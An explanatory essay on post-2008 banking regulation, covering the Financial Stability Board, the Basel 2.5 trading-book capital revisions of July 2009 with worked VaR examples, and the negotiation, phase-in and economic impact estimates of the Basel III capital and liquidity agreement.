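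The pay guidance was a good start, but pay was an easy subject. Supervisors could cover much of the guidance in their ordinary reviews of banks' risk management, without waiting for agreement on a new minimum capital ratio. Bankers' bonuses were also deeply unpopular, so governments had little to lose by acting. Success on pay is therefore weak evidence of how the Board would fare with a rule that raised the cost of lending.

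### A stronger body or a renamed one

Those who think the Board was really stronger than the Forum can point to its wider membership and its members' commitment to peer review. China, India and Brazil had no seat at the Forum before 2009, and it would have been harder to justify applying rules agreed without them to their banks. Heads of government had also committed themselves to the Board's work by endorsing its texts and asking for reports before their next meeting, whereas the Forum had mostly answered to finance ministers and central bank governors.

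A sceptic could say that the leaders merely renamed the Financial Stability Forum. The Board still worked by consensus and without legal force, and much of its early agenda came from the report of April 2008. That report already included some of the Board's new tasks, such as closer work with the IMF and joint reviews of standard setters. The largest change, the addition of new members, came before the Forum was renamed.

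The dates support the sceptics on the speed of agreement. The Board first met at the end of June 2009, too late to have contributed to anything regulators delivered by the London summit, and the Basel Committee finished its trading-book package only about two weeks after the Board's first meeting. The old Forum and the committees around it did most of the early work, under pressure from the leaders. The case that the Board was a real improvement on the Forum rests on implementation, because under the charter a government that fell behind would have to explain itself to its peers. How much that mattered would depend on whether governments minded criticism from one another.

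## The July 2009 revisions to the market-risk rules

On 13 July 2009, 301 days after Lehman Brothers failed, the Basel Committee published new capital requirements for banks' trading books. They formed the core of the package now known as Basel 2.5 and roughly tripled, on average, the capital that large banks needed against market losses. This was fast for a standard full of numerical requirements, since Basel II had taken five years from first draft to final text. The Committee was quick partly because it had started early, agreeing the basis of one of the main additions in 2005. It published its drafts of the others only after Lehman failed, and it could write them quickly because they reused models and charges that banks already had.

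### The 1996 formula

The revisions changed the 1996 amendment, which let a bank use an approved value-at-risk (VaR) model to calculate its capital charge. If a bank's ten-day VaR at 99% is €10 million, it should lose more than that in only 1% of ten-day periods, but VaR does not measure how much more. Banks estimated VaR from past price movements and had to use at least one year of data.

The charge depended on the latest VaR and on its recent average:

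charge = the higher of yesterday's VaR and 3 × average VaR over the past 60 business days

The average almost always determined the charge, because the previous day's VaR counted only if it was more than three times the average. A bank whose model had forecast badly had to raise the multiplier by as much as 1. To combine the charge with the 8% requirement for loans, the bank multiplied it by 12.5 (the inverse of 8%) and added the result to its risk-weighted assets.

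Banks had complained about the multiplier when they saw the draft in 1995, and some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one. The Basel Committee answered that price movements often differ from the simple statistical patterns in the models, that volatility can change abruptly, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. It also noted that a short observation period could produce a very low measure of risk if markets were unusually calm. It still required a year of data, but the formula did not ensure that the year included any bad weeks. In December 1996, after estimates based on the portfolios of several major banks, the Basel Committee (1996) confirmed the multiplier of 3. Even with the multiplier, models generally led to a lower charge than the standard method. The Committee regarded this as an incentive to build good models.

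### What the formula missed

By mid-2007 banks were calculating VaR from a year in which most markets had been quiet, so they could hold large positions with little capital. Once the data included the turmoil that followed, VaR rose, and banks needed more capital just as losses were reducing what they had.

The ten-day period was also too short. It made sense only if a bank could sell or hedge its positions within two weeks, and in the crisis banks were stuck with many credit products for much longer. Most banks did not estimate ten-day losses directly but multiplied a one-day estimate by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The Basel Committee's *Guidelines for computing capital for incremental risk in the trading book* (2009) noted that a bank can expect to lose more than its one-day VaR two or three times a year, so the figure may not reflect larger, rarer losses. Scaling it up to ten days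 may also miss a fall in prices that continues for weeks or months.

Defaults were even harder to fit into the formula. A bond with a 0.5% chance of defaulting within a year has only about a 0.02% chance of defaulting within ten trading days. If a bank holds only that bond, a 99% VaR leaves out the default loss, and multiplying the VaR by three does not add it back. The Basel Committee's *Guidelines for Computing Capital for Incremental Default Risk in the Trading Book* (2007) had already pointed out that no multiplier could correct this.

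According to the Committee, VaR did not capture most of the large trading-book losses of the crisis. These losses came mainly from downgrades, a rise in the extra yield that investors demanded on risky debt, and the disappearance of buyers. Few came from actual defaults, so a new charge for defaults alone would not have been enough.

### Stressed VaR

The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) kept the old charge and added another of the same form. A bank now had to calculate VaR again for its present positions, still at 99% over ten days, with data from a continuous 12-month period of significant financial stress. The supervisor had to approve the period. The Committee suggested that a year containing the losses of 2007 and 2008 would suit many portfolios. Banks had to recalculate this stressed VaR at least once a week. The formula became:

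charge = the higher of yesterday's VaR and m × average VaR, plus the higher of the latest stressed VaR and n × average stressed VaR

Both averages cover 60 business days, and both multipliers, m and n, are at least 3.

A hypothetical bank has an average VaR of €10 million and an average stressed VaR of €25 million. The ratio, 2.5, is close to the average of 2.6 that the Basel Committee reported a few months later in its *Analysis of the trading book quantitative impact study* (2009). Markets later become as turbulent as in the stress period, and the bank's ordinary VaR also rises to €25 million, even though its positions stay the same.

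| € million | Average VaR | Average stressed VaR | Charge under the 1996 formula | Charge under the 2009 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm markets | 10 | 25 | 30 | 105 |
| Turbulent markets | 25 | 25 | 75 | 150 |

In calm markets, the new formula raises the charge from €30 million to €105 million, before any charge for defaults. The Committee also expected stressed VaR to make capital requirements less cyclical. In the example it does so in percentage terms, since the charge rises by 43% in the turmoil instead of 150%. But the bank must still find the same extra €45 million at the worst moment. The improvement is that it enters the turmoil with €105 million of capital behind its trading book instead of €30 million.

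### The incremental risk charge

The incremental risk charge covers defaults and changes in credit ratings. It applies to ordinary bonds and credit derivatives, but not to securitisations, when a bank uses its own model for the risks of individual issuers. The bank must estimate the loss that it has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding over one year. The estimate therefore includes the default of the bond in the earlier example, because its yearly probability of 0.5% is higher than 0.1%.

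A trading desk does not usually keep the same bonds for a year, so the charge allows for some turnover. The bank estimates how long it would need to sell or hedge each position in a stressed market without moving the price much. The Basel Committee called this the liquidity horizon and set a minimum of three months. If a bond rated A loses that rating within those three months, the model records the loss and then replaces the bond with another A-rated one. The bank may not assume it would stop taking risks after a bad quarter. The October 2007 draft had allowed a horizon as short as ten business days, but the January 2009 draft of the Committee's *Guidelines for computing capital for incremental risk in the trading book* (2009) contained the three-month minimum.

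The bank takes the latest estimate or the 12-week average, whichever is higher, and adds it to the VaR charges. The draft gave no discount for the possibility that defaults and falls in market prices would not coincide, because the relation between them was "not currently well understood". In the Committee's later study, the incremental charge added on average about as much as the entire old market-risk requirement. For the invented bank in calm markets, that would add roughly €30 million, for a total of €135 million.

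### Securitisations, and an exception for some of them

In a securitisation, a bank pools loans or other debts and sells claims on the pool, often in layers called tranches that absorb losses in a fixed order. *The Basel 2 agenda for 2009* (Cornford, 2009) gives an example of a pool divided into four tranches. The first bears losses up to 5% of the pool, the second those from 5% to 15%, the third those from 15% to 25%, and the fourth any above 25%. If the pool loses 1%, investors in the first tranche lose 20% of their money. If it loses 10%, the first tranche loses all its value and the second loses half.

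A resecuritisation repeats the process with tranches from other pools. Suppose a bank collects the 5-to-15% tranches from many pools and divides this new pool in the same way. Investors in the new pool lose nothing as long as each original pool loses no more than 5%. If each original pool loses 10%, every tranche the bank collected loses half its value. The new pool's first three tranches then lose everything, and even the safest loses a third. Ratings and models based on a quiet period gave little warning of such a jump in losses.

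The Committee did not yet trust banks' models to measure the default and downgrade risks of all securitised products. It therefore applied the charges of the banking book, which contains the loans and other assets that a bank does not hold for trading, to securitisations in the trading book. This also gave banks less reason to move an asset from one book to the other to save capital. Under the standard method, the charges as a share of the position were:

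| Credit rating | Securitisation | Resecuritisation |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| A+ to A− | 4% | 8% |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 8% | 18% |
| BB+ to BB− | 28% | 52% |
| Lower, or in most cases unrated | Full deduction from capital | Full deduction from capital |

These charges depended heavily on ratings. A AAA-rated resecuritisation of €100 million required only €3.2 million of capital, far less than the loss on the safest tranche in the example above. Cornford had observed that most of Basel II's securitisation rules relied directly or indirectly on credit ratings, and therefore on the integrity of the rating process. The new charges kept that weakness, though they treated a resecuritisation as riskier than a securitisation with the same rating.

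The Committee made an exception for correlation trading, in which dealers buy and sell tranches tied to the debts of groups of companies and hedge them with credit derivatives on single companies or on an index. The name comes from the fact that the value of the tranches depends partly on how likely the companies are to default together. The exception covered only portfolios whose underlying debts traded in a liquid market, and it excluded resecuritisations and anything based on mortgages or consumer loans.

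With its supervisor's approval, a bank could use its own model to calculate a comprehensive risk charge for this portfolio, again at 99.9% confidence over one year. The model had to cover all price risks, including the order in which companies default, changes in the market's estimate of correlation, and the cost of adjusting hedges. The bank also had to run prescribed stress tests every week and report the results to its supervisor at least quarterly. The supervisor could require the bank to hold more capital if the tests showed a shortfall.

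The exception made some sense, because a charge that ignored hedges would have discouraged dealers from hedging. But in January 2009 the Committee had said that models of securitisation risk were not reliable enough to allow credit for hedging, and six months later it allowed models for some of the most complicated products banks traded. It also adopted the exception but left decisions on the stress tests and a minimum charge for 2010.

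### Four years of drafts

The incremental risk charge began as a July 2005 agreement between the Basel Committee and IOSCO, which covered only defaults and only in general terms. The Committee published detailed guidelines in October 2007. It reviewed the comments in March 2008 and, in light of the first losses of the crisis, decided to extend the charge beyond defaults. The resulting drafts, including the Basel Committee's *Computing Capital for Incremental Risk in the Trading Book* (2008), appeared on 22 July 2008, 55 days before Lehman failed.

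The Basel Committee issued the next drafts on 16 January 2009, two months after the G20 leaders had asked for stronger capital requirements for complex credit products. The drafts contained stressed VaR and the new treatment of securitisations. The Committee approved the final package at its meeting of 8 and 9 July and published it on 13 July (Basel Committee, 2009).

| Part of the package | Position when Lehman failed | What the Committee did afterwards |
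|---|---|---|
| Incremental risk charge | Agreement of 2005, drafts of October 2007 and July 2008 | Limited the July 2008 draft to defaults and rating changes |
| Standards for VaR models | Draft of July 2008 | Adopted them nearly unchanged |
| Securitisations | Interim rule for resecuritisations promised, no text | Applied banking-book charges to securitisations in general |
| Stressed VaR | No published draft | Published a draft in January 2009 and adopted it in July |
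| Correlation trading | No draft of the comprehensive charge | Added the exception in July 2009 |
| Shares in diversified, liquid portfolios | Reduced charge of 4% under the standard method | Raised the charge to 8% |

Much of the July 2009 text, including parts of the standards for VaR models, was already written in 2008. The Basel Committee's *Proposed revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2008) proposed requiring banks to update their market data at least monthly and to justify leaving out of VaR any factor that they used to price a product. The final text kept both requirements in almost the same words.

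Some of the later changes made the package less strict. The July 2008 draft would have extended the incremental charge to large movements in credit spreads and share prices, but the January 2009 draft dropped that extension. Stressed VaR covered some of the same risk, though over ten days instead of a year.

Stressed VaR is the best evidence that regulators could write a new rule quickly during the crisis. Its first published draft appeared 123 days after Lehman failed, and it became part of the final standard 178 days later. The idea was simple, and banks with approved models already had most of what they needed to calculate it. In July 2008 the Committee had mentioned only a review of the VaR approach over a longer horizon. Lehman's failure and the losses that followed probably brought this work forward, although the published drafts don't show when the working group first discussed stressed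 VaR.

The Committee also shortened its consultations, allowing 126 days for comments on the October 2007 draft, 85 days on the July 2008 draft and 56 days on the January 2009 draft. The last round produced 30 comment letters, compared with more than 250 on the second draft of Basel II. The Committee's membership grew that year, but the working group did not have to start again with the new members. Brazil was the only country on the working group's July list that had not been on its January list.

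The 301 days are a fair measure of how long it took to agree on stressed VaR, but they cover only the last part of the four-year process behind the incremental charge.

### The impact study appeared after adoption

In early 2009 the Committee collected data from 43 banks in ten countries on how much the new rules would raise their capital requirements. It published the results on 15 October, three months after adopting the rules. The increases below are percentages of each bank's existing capital requirement for market risk.

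| Source of the increase | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed VaR | 110.8 | 63.2 | 7.2 | 694.5 |
| Incremental risk charge | 102.7 | 60.4 | −38.3 | 534.5 |
| Resecuritisations | 92.7 | 1.8 | −65.0 | 904.2 |
| Shares under the standard method | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| All changes in the study | 223.7 | 102.0 | −19.5 | 1,112.8 |

The mean increase of 223.7% took requirements to 3.2 times their old level, while the median bank's requirement doubled. A few banks with large holdings of resecuritisations account for much of the gap between the mean and the median. Of the 28 banks that reported on these products, ten faced an increase of more than 50% from them alone, while the typical bank faced hardly any. The Committee, in an announcement reposted by DerivSource, put the increase in average requirements at "two to three times their current levels", slightly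 below the actual mean.

These percentages translate into smaller increases in a bank's total requirement, because market risk made up only 7.3% of it on average. Total requirements rose by a mean of 11.5% and a median of 3.2%, although one bank's rose by 85%. Jones (2009) reported in *Banks face doubling of trading book capital* that regulators had already warned banks to expect trading book capital requirements to double or triple from relatively low levels.

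The figures were incomplete, and most of the gaps made them too low. Only 25 banks estimated the incremental charge, and the Basel Committee counted missing estimates as zero. It left out the correlation-trading portfolio, because the exception for it did not exist when the banks did their calculations. It also left out the charges for securitisations other than resecuritisations. *Trading book rules fail to shed light on bank capital needs*, a trade-press article of October 2009, criticised the absence of securitised assets. But to show the long-term effect, the Committee used VaR from a quieter time, such as the end of 2006, where a bank could supply it. This made the percentage increases larger than they would have been against the higher VaR of late 2008.

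The study also suggests that much of the package was new after Lehman. The new parts (stressed VaR, the resecuritisation charges and the higher charge for shares) make up about two thirds of the increase if one adds the means for each part, and about half if one adds the medians. Both figures are approximate because different banks reported on different parts.

Impact studies had helped the Committee set the level of the requirements in Basel II. For the July 2009 revisions, it adopted the numbers first and promised to review them after an impact study. In October it announced that it would keep them. The Committee did have some evidence when it adopted the numbers, because it had collected data on default risk in late 2007, and trading losses well above the old requirements left little doubt that banks needed more capital. It was harder to tell whether the requirement should double or quadruple,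 and the Committee decided this before outsiders could see the figures.

### A start date that kept moving

The October 2007 draft required banks with approved models to comply by 1 January 2010. The July 2008 draft kept that date for defaults and rating changes but gave banks another year for the other risks it covered. Agreement became more urgent after Lehman failed, but in January 2009 the Committee proposed a later starting date, December 2010, for the whole package.

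The Basel Committee (2009) promised not to raise the global minimum ratios during a period of stress, when higher requirements might have led banks to lend less or sell assets. The delay left banks' trading books under rules that the Committee itself considered inadequate. Wider use of the new rules also depended on national authorities, and in the autumn of 2009, Asset Securitization Report's *Basel Rule on Trading to Force Capital Up* noted that American regulators were still working on their version.

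On 18 June 2010 the Basel Committee's *Adjustments to the Basel II market risk framework* (2010) moved the latest start date from 31 December 2010 to 31 December 2011. The Committee wanted to give supervisors more time to review changes to banks' models. It had also raised its estimate of the new requirement for large international banks, to an average of three to four times the old one.

The June decision filled the gap in the correlation-trading rules by setting a minimum charge. A bank using its own model would need at least 8% of the charge under the standard method. If the standard charge was €100 million, the bank needed at least €8 million, so using a model could still cut the requirement by up to 92%. This floor was low, given the Committee's recent concerns about models for these products.

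For other securitisations, the Committee confirmed that a bank must normally add the charge on positions it owned to the charge on positions it had sold short, which gain when prices fall. For the first two years after the rules took effect, however, the bank had to meet only the larger charge. A bank with charges of €60 million and €50 million would temporarily need €60 million instead of €110 million.

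The Basel Committee's consolidated text, *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (February 2011), included these adjustments and the missing guidance on stress tests. In November 2011, a month before the new start date, the Committee was still updating its answers to questions about the rules.

The European Union put the trading-book rules into a directive of November 2010, which member states had to apply from 31 December 2011. American regulators approved their final rule in June 2012, and it took effect on 1 January 2013. The Basel text used credit ratings to set the charges for securitisations, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform law after the crisis, required regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. They had to find another way to set those charges.

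| | Triggering event | Final text | Start date set in the text | Entry into force | Implementation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15 September 2008 | 13 July 2009 | 31 December 2010 | 31 December 2011 | About 2½ years |
| United States | 15 September 2008 | 13 July 2009 | 31 December 2010 | 1 January 2013 | About 3½ years |

Regulators agreed the revisions ten months after Lehman failed, or 21 months after if you include the later text that added a floor for correlation trading. Implementation took longer than agreement in either case, and the American rule came into force more than four years after Lehman's failure.

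### Overlapping charges

The new formula counts some risks twice. VaR and stressed VaR measure possible losses on the same positions over the same ten-day period, and the bank adds them. When the recent past is the period of stress, as in the second row of the invented example, the two are equal and the capital requirement is double the old one. A single measure based on a bad year, with a multiplier chosen to give the desired amount of capital, would have been easier to understand.

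The other additions make it hard to say what the total represents. VaR measures losses at 99% confidence over ten days, and the incremental charge measures them at 99.9% over a year, so their sum does not correspond to any particular probability of loss. The multiplier of 3 had already made the old requirement something of a rule of thumb, and the 2009 text combined several such rules. For correlation trading, it expressly ruled out any adjustment for double counting between the comprehensive charge and the other measures. Overlap was less of a problem for ordinary bonds, because banks could leave defaults and rating changes out of VaR if the incremental charge covered them.

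Double counting raises the capital banks must hold, which they had too little of in the crisis, but it can also distort their choice of positions. If a hedged position attracts three charges and a riskier one attracts only one, banks have a reason to favour the riskier position, even if the average requirement is high.

The Basel Committee's defence was that it had intended the package as an interim repair. The January 2009 draft of *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) introduced stressed VaR and also announced a longer-term, fundamental review of the trading rules. This is a good reason to accept rough rules for a short time. Adding charges was cautious when nobody knew how far the risks overlapped, and banks could calculate most of the charges with models they already had. The defence is less convincing for rules that stay in force for many years, and because of national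 delays, the interim rules had barely begun when their replacement came under discussion. The Committee published *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements* (2012), its first draft of a full rewrite, on 3 May 2012, eight months before the interim rules took effect in the United States. In it, the Committee acknowledged that the 2009 revisions had largely kept the existing regulatory definitions.

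## The Basel III capital and liquidity agreement of 2010

The trading-book package of July 2009 left the general capital requirement at 8% of risk-weighted assets. When the Basel Committee approved that package, it also announced a wider programme covering the quality of capital, buffers that banks could draw on in bad years, and a limit on borrowing that did not depend on risk weights. It published drafts in December 2009, slightly earlier than promised, and the final rules, known as Basel III, on 16 December 2010, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financial regulatory reform*. The final rules came a year after the drafts and 27 months after Lehman Brothers failed.

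Negotiators agreed Basel III much faster than Basel II, which took five years from first draft to final text. Reuters' *Reining in the Banks* (2010) overstated the difference by contrasting about a year of serious negotiation for Basel III with a decade for Basel II. Part of Basel III also remained unfinished in 2010. The Basel Committee completed one of the agreement's two liquidity ratios only in October 2014, almost five years after the first draft.

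### The new ratios

Under Basel II, at least half of a bank's required capital had to be tier 1, and only half of that had to be common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits). The rest of tier 1 could be debt-like securities, some of which absorbed no losses in the crisis while the bank kept operating.

| Requirement | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets | 2%, before deductions | 4.5%, after deductions |
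| Tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | 4% | 6% |
| Total capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | 8% | 8% |
| Conservation buffer, in common equity | None | 2.5% |
| Countercyclical buffer | None | 0% to 2.5% |
| Leverage ratio: tier 1 capital ÷ total exposures | None | 3% |
| Liquidity coverage ratio: liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress | None | 100% |
| Net stable funding ratio: available ÷ required stable funding | None | 100% |

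The deductions remove assets that may be worth little when a bank is in trouble, such as tax credits it can use only if it earns profits. The conservation buffer brings the common equity requirement to 7%. A bank between 4.5% and 7% may continue to operate but must limit dividends and bonuses, and the limits tighten as it approaches the 4.5% minimum. During the crisis, some banks kept paying out money while their capital shrank, partly because no bank wanted to be the first to stop.

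National authorities switch on the countercyclical buffer when credit is growing dangerously fast. The leverage ratio limits a bank's exposures to about 33 times its tier 1 capital, counting a government bond and a risky loan equally.

The liquidity ratios are meant to keep a bank from running out of cash. If a bank would pay out €50 billion and receive €20 billion in a month of severe stress, the liquidity coverage ratio requires it to hold €30 billion of assets it can sell easily. The net stable funding ratio covers a year and requires long-term funding for long-term loans. It weights each source of funding by how likely it is to stay and each asset by how much lasting funding it needs.

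### One balance sheet under both sets of rules

The table shows how a hypothetical bank could fund the same assets under Basel II and Basel III. The bank has assets of €1,000 billion and just meets the Basel II minimum. Its risk-weighted assets are €500 billion, kept the same under both sets of rules for simplicity. Its assets include a €4 billion tax credit that Basel III deducts from capital but its old national rules did not.

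| € billion | Basel II minimum | Basel III minimum | Basel III minimum plus conservation buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity in the accounts | 10 | 26.5 | 39 |
| Deduction | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Common equity that counts | 10 (2%) | 22.5 (4.5%) | 35 (7%) |
| Other tier 1 capital | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Other capital, mainly subordinated debt | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total capital that counts | 40 (8%) | 40 (8%) | 52.5 (10.5%) |
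| Deposits and other borrowing | 960 | 956 | 943.5 |
| Tier 1 capital ÷ total assets | 2% | 3% | 4.25% |

Although the figure is 8% under both Basel II and Basel III, the bank now needs far more common equity. Without the tax credit, it had only €6 billion under Basel II, and it now needs €35 billion, almost six times as much. Stephen Cecchetti, an economist who worked on the official impact forecasts, later estimated on VoxEU that risk-weighted requirements had risen from close to zero by a factor of 10 to 20, because Basel III also covered more assets.

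### Design in July, numbers in September

On 26 July 2010 the GHOS reached "broad agreement" on the definition of capital, the leverage ratio and the liquidity standard, but left the timetable and how much capital banks would need to its September meeting, according to the Basel Committee's *The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision reach broad agreement* (2010). The July agreement kept the structure of the December drafts but changed the definition of capital, the leverage ratio and the buffers, among other things, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Basel III Capital and Liquidity Reforms Modified but Remain Largely Intact* (2010). Investors thought the July version was milder, and European bank shares rose the next day.

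Only Germany withheld its approval. As Blackstone and Enrich (2010) reported in *Germany Holds Out for Better Deal at Basel*, its savings banks and state-sector banks relied on "silent participations", non-voting stakes that often had a repayment date. Most other countries wanted to exclude such instruments from core capital. German officials also argued that nobody could judge a definition of capital without knowing the required ratio. A strict definition at 5% can indeed demand more capital than a loose one at 7%, but deciding the definition and the ratio together would have given every country a reason to reopen the definition whenever it disliked the ratio.

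In September, officials disagreed over how high the ratios should be and how long banks should have to meet them. Sheila Bair, who headed the American deposit insurer, and Daniel Zuberbühler of the Swiss banking regulator wanted higher ratios and a five-year transition, according to RealClearMarkets' *After Basel III, the Banks Aren't Any Safer* (2010). Axel Weber, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted lower ratios and ten years. Banking Day's *Basel III battle heating up* cited a newspaper report that the leaders of the United States, France, Germany and Japan had joined the discussions. On 12 September the GHOS agreed the ratios and a transition ending on 1 January 2019. That allowed a little over eight years, closer to Weber's ten than to Bair's five. G20 leaders endorsed the agreement in Seoul in November.

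Germany also gained from the details of the agreement. The leverage ratio, which its officials had resisted partly because of Deutsche Bank, would not become binding until 2018. The Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) allowed ten years to phase out certain instruments issued by banks that were not joint-stock companies. This exception fits the German public banks closely, though the text names no country. Australia, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia had too little government debt for their banks to hold as liquid assets, and in July the Committee accepted that such places needed special terms.

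Countries that wanted stricter rules could accept the compromise because it set only a minimum. Lyngen (2012) lists authorities in Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Austria among those calling for tougher standards, and Sweden's central bank intended to go further alone. Walter's *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* discusses Switzerland, the United States and China as countries that exceeded the agreed standards. EU members disagreed about this freedom. Markets Media reported that Britain wanted to keep the right to demand more of its banks, while France and Germany wanted uniform rules. They left the dispute until the EU wrote its law.

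### The price in time

The Financial Stability Board had promised calibrated standards by the end of 2010 and aimed to have them implemented by the end of 2012. The Committee met the first deadline. National rules were to start on 1 January 2013, but with half the eventual common equity requirement.

| 1 January | Common equity minimum | Conservation buffer | Total | Share of new deductions applied |
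|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | 0 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 2014 | 4% | 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | 0 | 4.5% | 40% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% | 60% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% | 80% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% | 100% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7% | 100% |

The GHOS wanted banks to meet the new ratios mainly from profits and ordinary share issues while they continued to lend. Its impact study found that large banks needed significant extra capital. But American regulators had shown in 2009 that banks could move faster. They stress-tested the 19 largest and told those that fell short to raise a total of $75 billion within six months. According to RealClearMarkets, the banks did it in two because they were eager to escape limits on pay and dividends. By the end of 2013, according to Cecchetti, the world's 102 largest banks had an average common equity ratio of 10.2% under the new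 definition, when the international minimum was still 3.5%. Some banks were below that average, but it suggests that most large banks did not need until 2019 to meet the new ratios.

The GHOS also agreed to test the leverage ratio until 2017 before making it binding. In January 2013, before any bank had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, the GHOS eased it. Banks could count some corporate bonds, shares and mortgage securities as liquid assets, and they needed a ratio of only 60% in 2015, rising to 100% in 2019.

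| Part of Basel III | Main text | Start date set in 2010 | In force in the EU | In force in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital minimums | December 2010 | January 2013 | January 2014 | January 2014, largest banks |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | December 2010, eased January 2013 | January 2015 | October 2015 | January 2015 |
| Leverage ratio | January 2014 | January 2018 | June 2021 | January 2018 |
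| Net stable funding ratio | October 2014 | January 2018 | June 2021 | July 2021 |

The EU and the United States brought the capital minimums into force about three years after the final text and five years and three months after Lehman failed. They brought the stable funding ratio into force nearly thirteen years after Lehman failed.

The agreement left other disputes for later. The Financial Stability Board and the Committee continued to discuss a surcharge on the largest banks, which France had already rejected. The Committee also had not decided whether debt that turns into shares in a crisis could count toward the buffers. In January 2011, a month after the supposedly final text, the GHOS endorsed further conditions for instruments other than common equity (Mondaq, 2011). The Committee did not finish its revisions to risk-weighted assets until December 2017, and it postponed their implementation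 in 2020. Simon Hills of the British Bankers' Association told Reuters that work done so quickly to a G20 timetable would need to be monitored and open to correction.

### What the banks and the regulators predicted

While the negotiators argued, the two sides published very different forecasts of the reforms' economic cost. On 10 June 2010, six weeks before the July meeting, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), the large banks' association, predicted that the reforms would cut annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points for five years. In a 2011 update, the IIF put the loss at 3.2% of output in five major economies and estimated that there would be 7.5 million fewer jobs, HousingWire reported.

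In the IIF's model, banks had to sell a large volume of new shares and bonds, investors demanded higher returns to buy them, and the banks passed the cost on to borrowers. In the update, interest rates for American borrowers rose by almost five percentage points on average. Elliott and Santos (2012), in *Estimating the Costs of Financial Regulation*, a draft for the IMF, considered this implausibly high. They thought the IIF had exaggerated how much extra return investors would want and underestimated how far banks could cut costs. The IIF also compared the new rules with the thin safety margins of the years before the crisis, so it attributed to regulation the cost of extra safety that investors would have demanded anyway.

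Their comparison with a forecast from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is more informative. OECD economists kept the IIF's assumptions about how banks would respond but used their own model of the wider economy, and the estimated loss after five years fell from about 3% to 0.75%. Most of the IIF's figure therefore came from its link between credit and output rather than from its knowledge of banking.

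The Macroeconomic Assessment Group, chaired by Cecchetti, produced the official forecast. The chairs of the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee had set up the group in February 2010. Central banks and regulators in 15 countries, along with several international bodies, ran their own models on common scenarios, and the group took the median of the results. In its August report, the group estimated that each extra percentage point of capital, introduced over four years, would leave output 0.19% below its previous path at the worst point. Other countries tightening at the same time accounted for 0.03 percentage points of this.

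The final report, the Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), used 97 simulations and assumed the eight-year transition. It now estimated that each percentage point increase in the capital ratio would lower GDP by 0.17%. The whole increase would lower GDP by 0.22% after 35 quarters, or slow growth by 0.03 percentage points a year. The 0.22% reflects the banks' shortfall at the end of 2009. Large banks then had a common equity ratio of about 5.7% under the new definition, 1.3 points short of 7%, and 1.3 times 0.17% is 0.22%.

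Doubling the transition from four years to eight reduced the worst loss per point only from 0.19% to 0.17%. The longer transition spread the loss over more years, but on the official estimates there was little reason to wait until 2019. The loss per point also depended on whether central banks responded by lowering interest rates. Before effects from abroad, it was 0.11% to 0.14% in models where they did and 0.18% to 0.21% in models where they did not. Some simulations gave losses above 0.5%. The 0.22% figure also excluded the liquidity rules and the later surcharge on the largest banks. With the surcharge, the Bank for International Settlements' *Assessment of the macroeconomic impact of higher loss absorbency* put the worst loss at 0.34%.

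Both forecasters had a stake in the answer. Regulators objected that the IIF relied on assumptions, but their own group relied on them too. The early evidence favoured the official side. In 2014 Cecchetti compared the forecasts with outcomes and found that, outside the euro area, lending had grown and the gap between banks' borrowing and lending rates had barely moved. About two thirds of the increase in capital had come from retained profits. But he was checking his own group's work, and very low interest rates had helped borrowers throughout, so his evidence is stronger against the IIF's 3% than in support of any exact official figure.

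### The Committee's own evaluation

The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (December 2022) gave a fuller answer by comparing banks that had been furthest from meeting the new requirements with banks that had been closer. The reasoning was that the rules should have changed the first group more.

Banks apparently became more resilient after the agreement. Weaker banks raised their common equity ratios more, and across the banking system the improvement came largely from new capital and little from cutting assets. Banks that had been short of liquid assets or stable funding also improved most. The cost of equity and debt fell further at banks with lower initial capital, so investors did not charge them more for the change. Market measures of the risk that one bank's distress would spread to others also improved.

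The Committee found "no robust evidence and only some indication" that banks with low initial ratios expanded their loans more slowly. Total lending grew in most countries. The Committee could not establish how well tier 1 instruments other than common equity absorb losses. It acknowledged that the rules had become more complex but did not assess whether simpler ones would have worked as well.

The comparison is reasonable, but it cannot fully separate the effects of regulation from those of market pressure. In 2011, investors were pressing weak banks to raise capital regardless of what the Committee did, and the Committee could only partly control for this. Most of its data end in 2019, after years of low interest rates and broadly stable growth. The Committee also did not measure how the rules affected banks' willingness to trade bonds and other securities for their clients.

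### Was 7% enough?

In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argued that the Basel III capital requirement was far too low. They proposed that equity should fund 20% to 30% of a bank's total assets, without risk weights. The invented bank would need at least €200 billion of equity, compared with €39 billion under Basel III. A 4% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out the €39 billion.

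Their main point was that a bank lends out its equity like any other funding rather than locking it away, so a bank with more equity simply borrows less. They also rejected the claim that equity is expensive because shareholders demand high returns. More equity makes shares safer, so shareholders should accept a lower return. If the invented bank loses 1% of its assets, its shareholders lose about a quarter of their money with €39 billion of equity, but only 5% with €200 billion. Debt looks cheap to banks partly because interest is tax-deductible and creditors expect a rescue, and taxpayers bear the cost of both.

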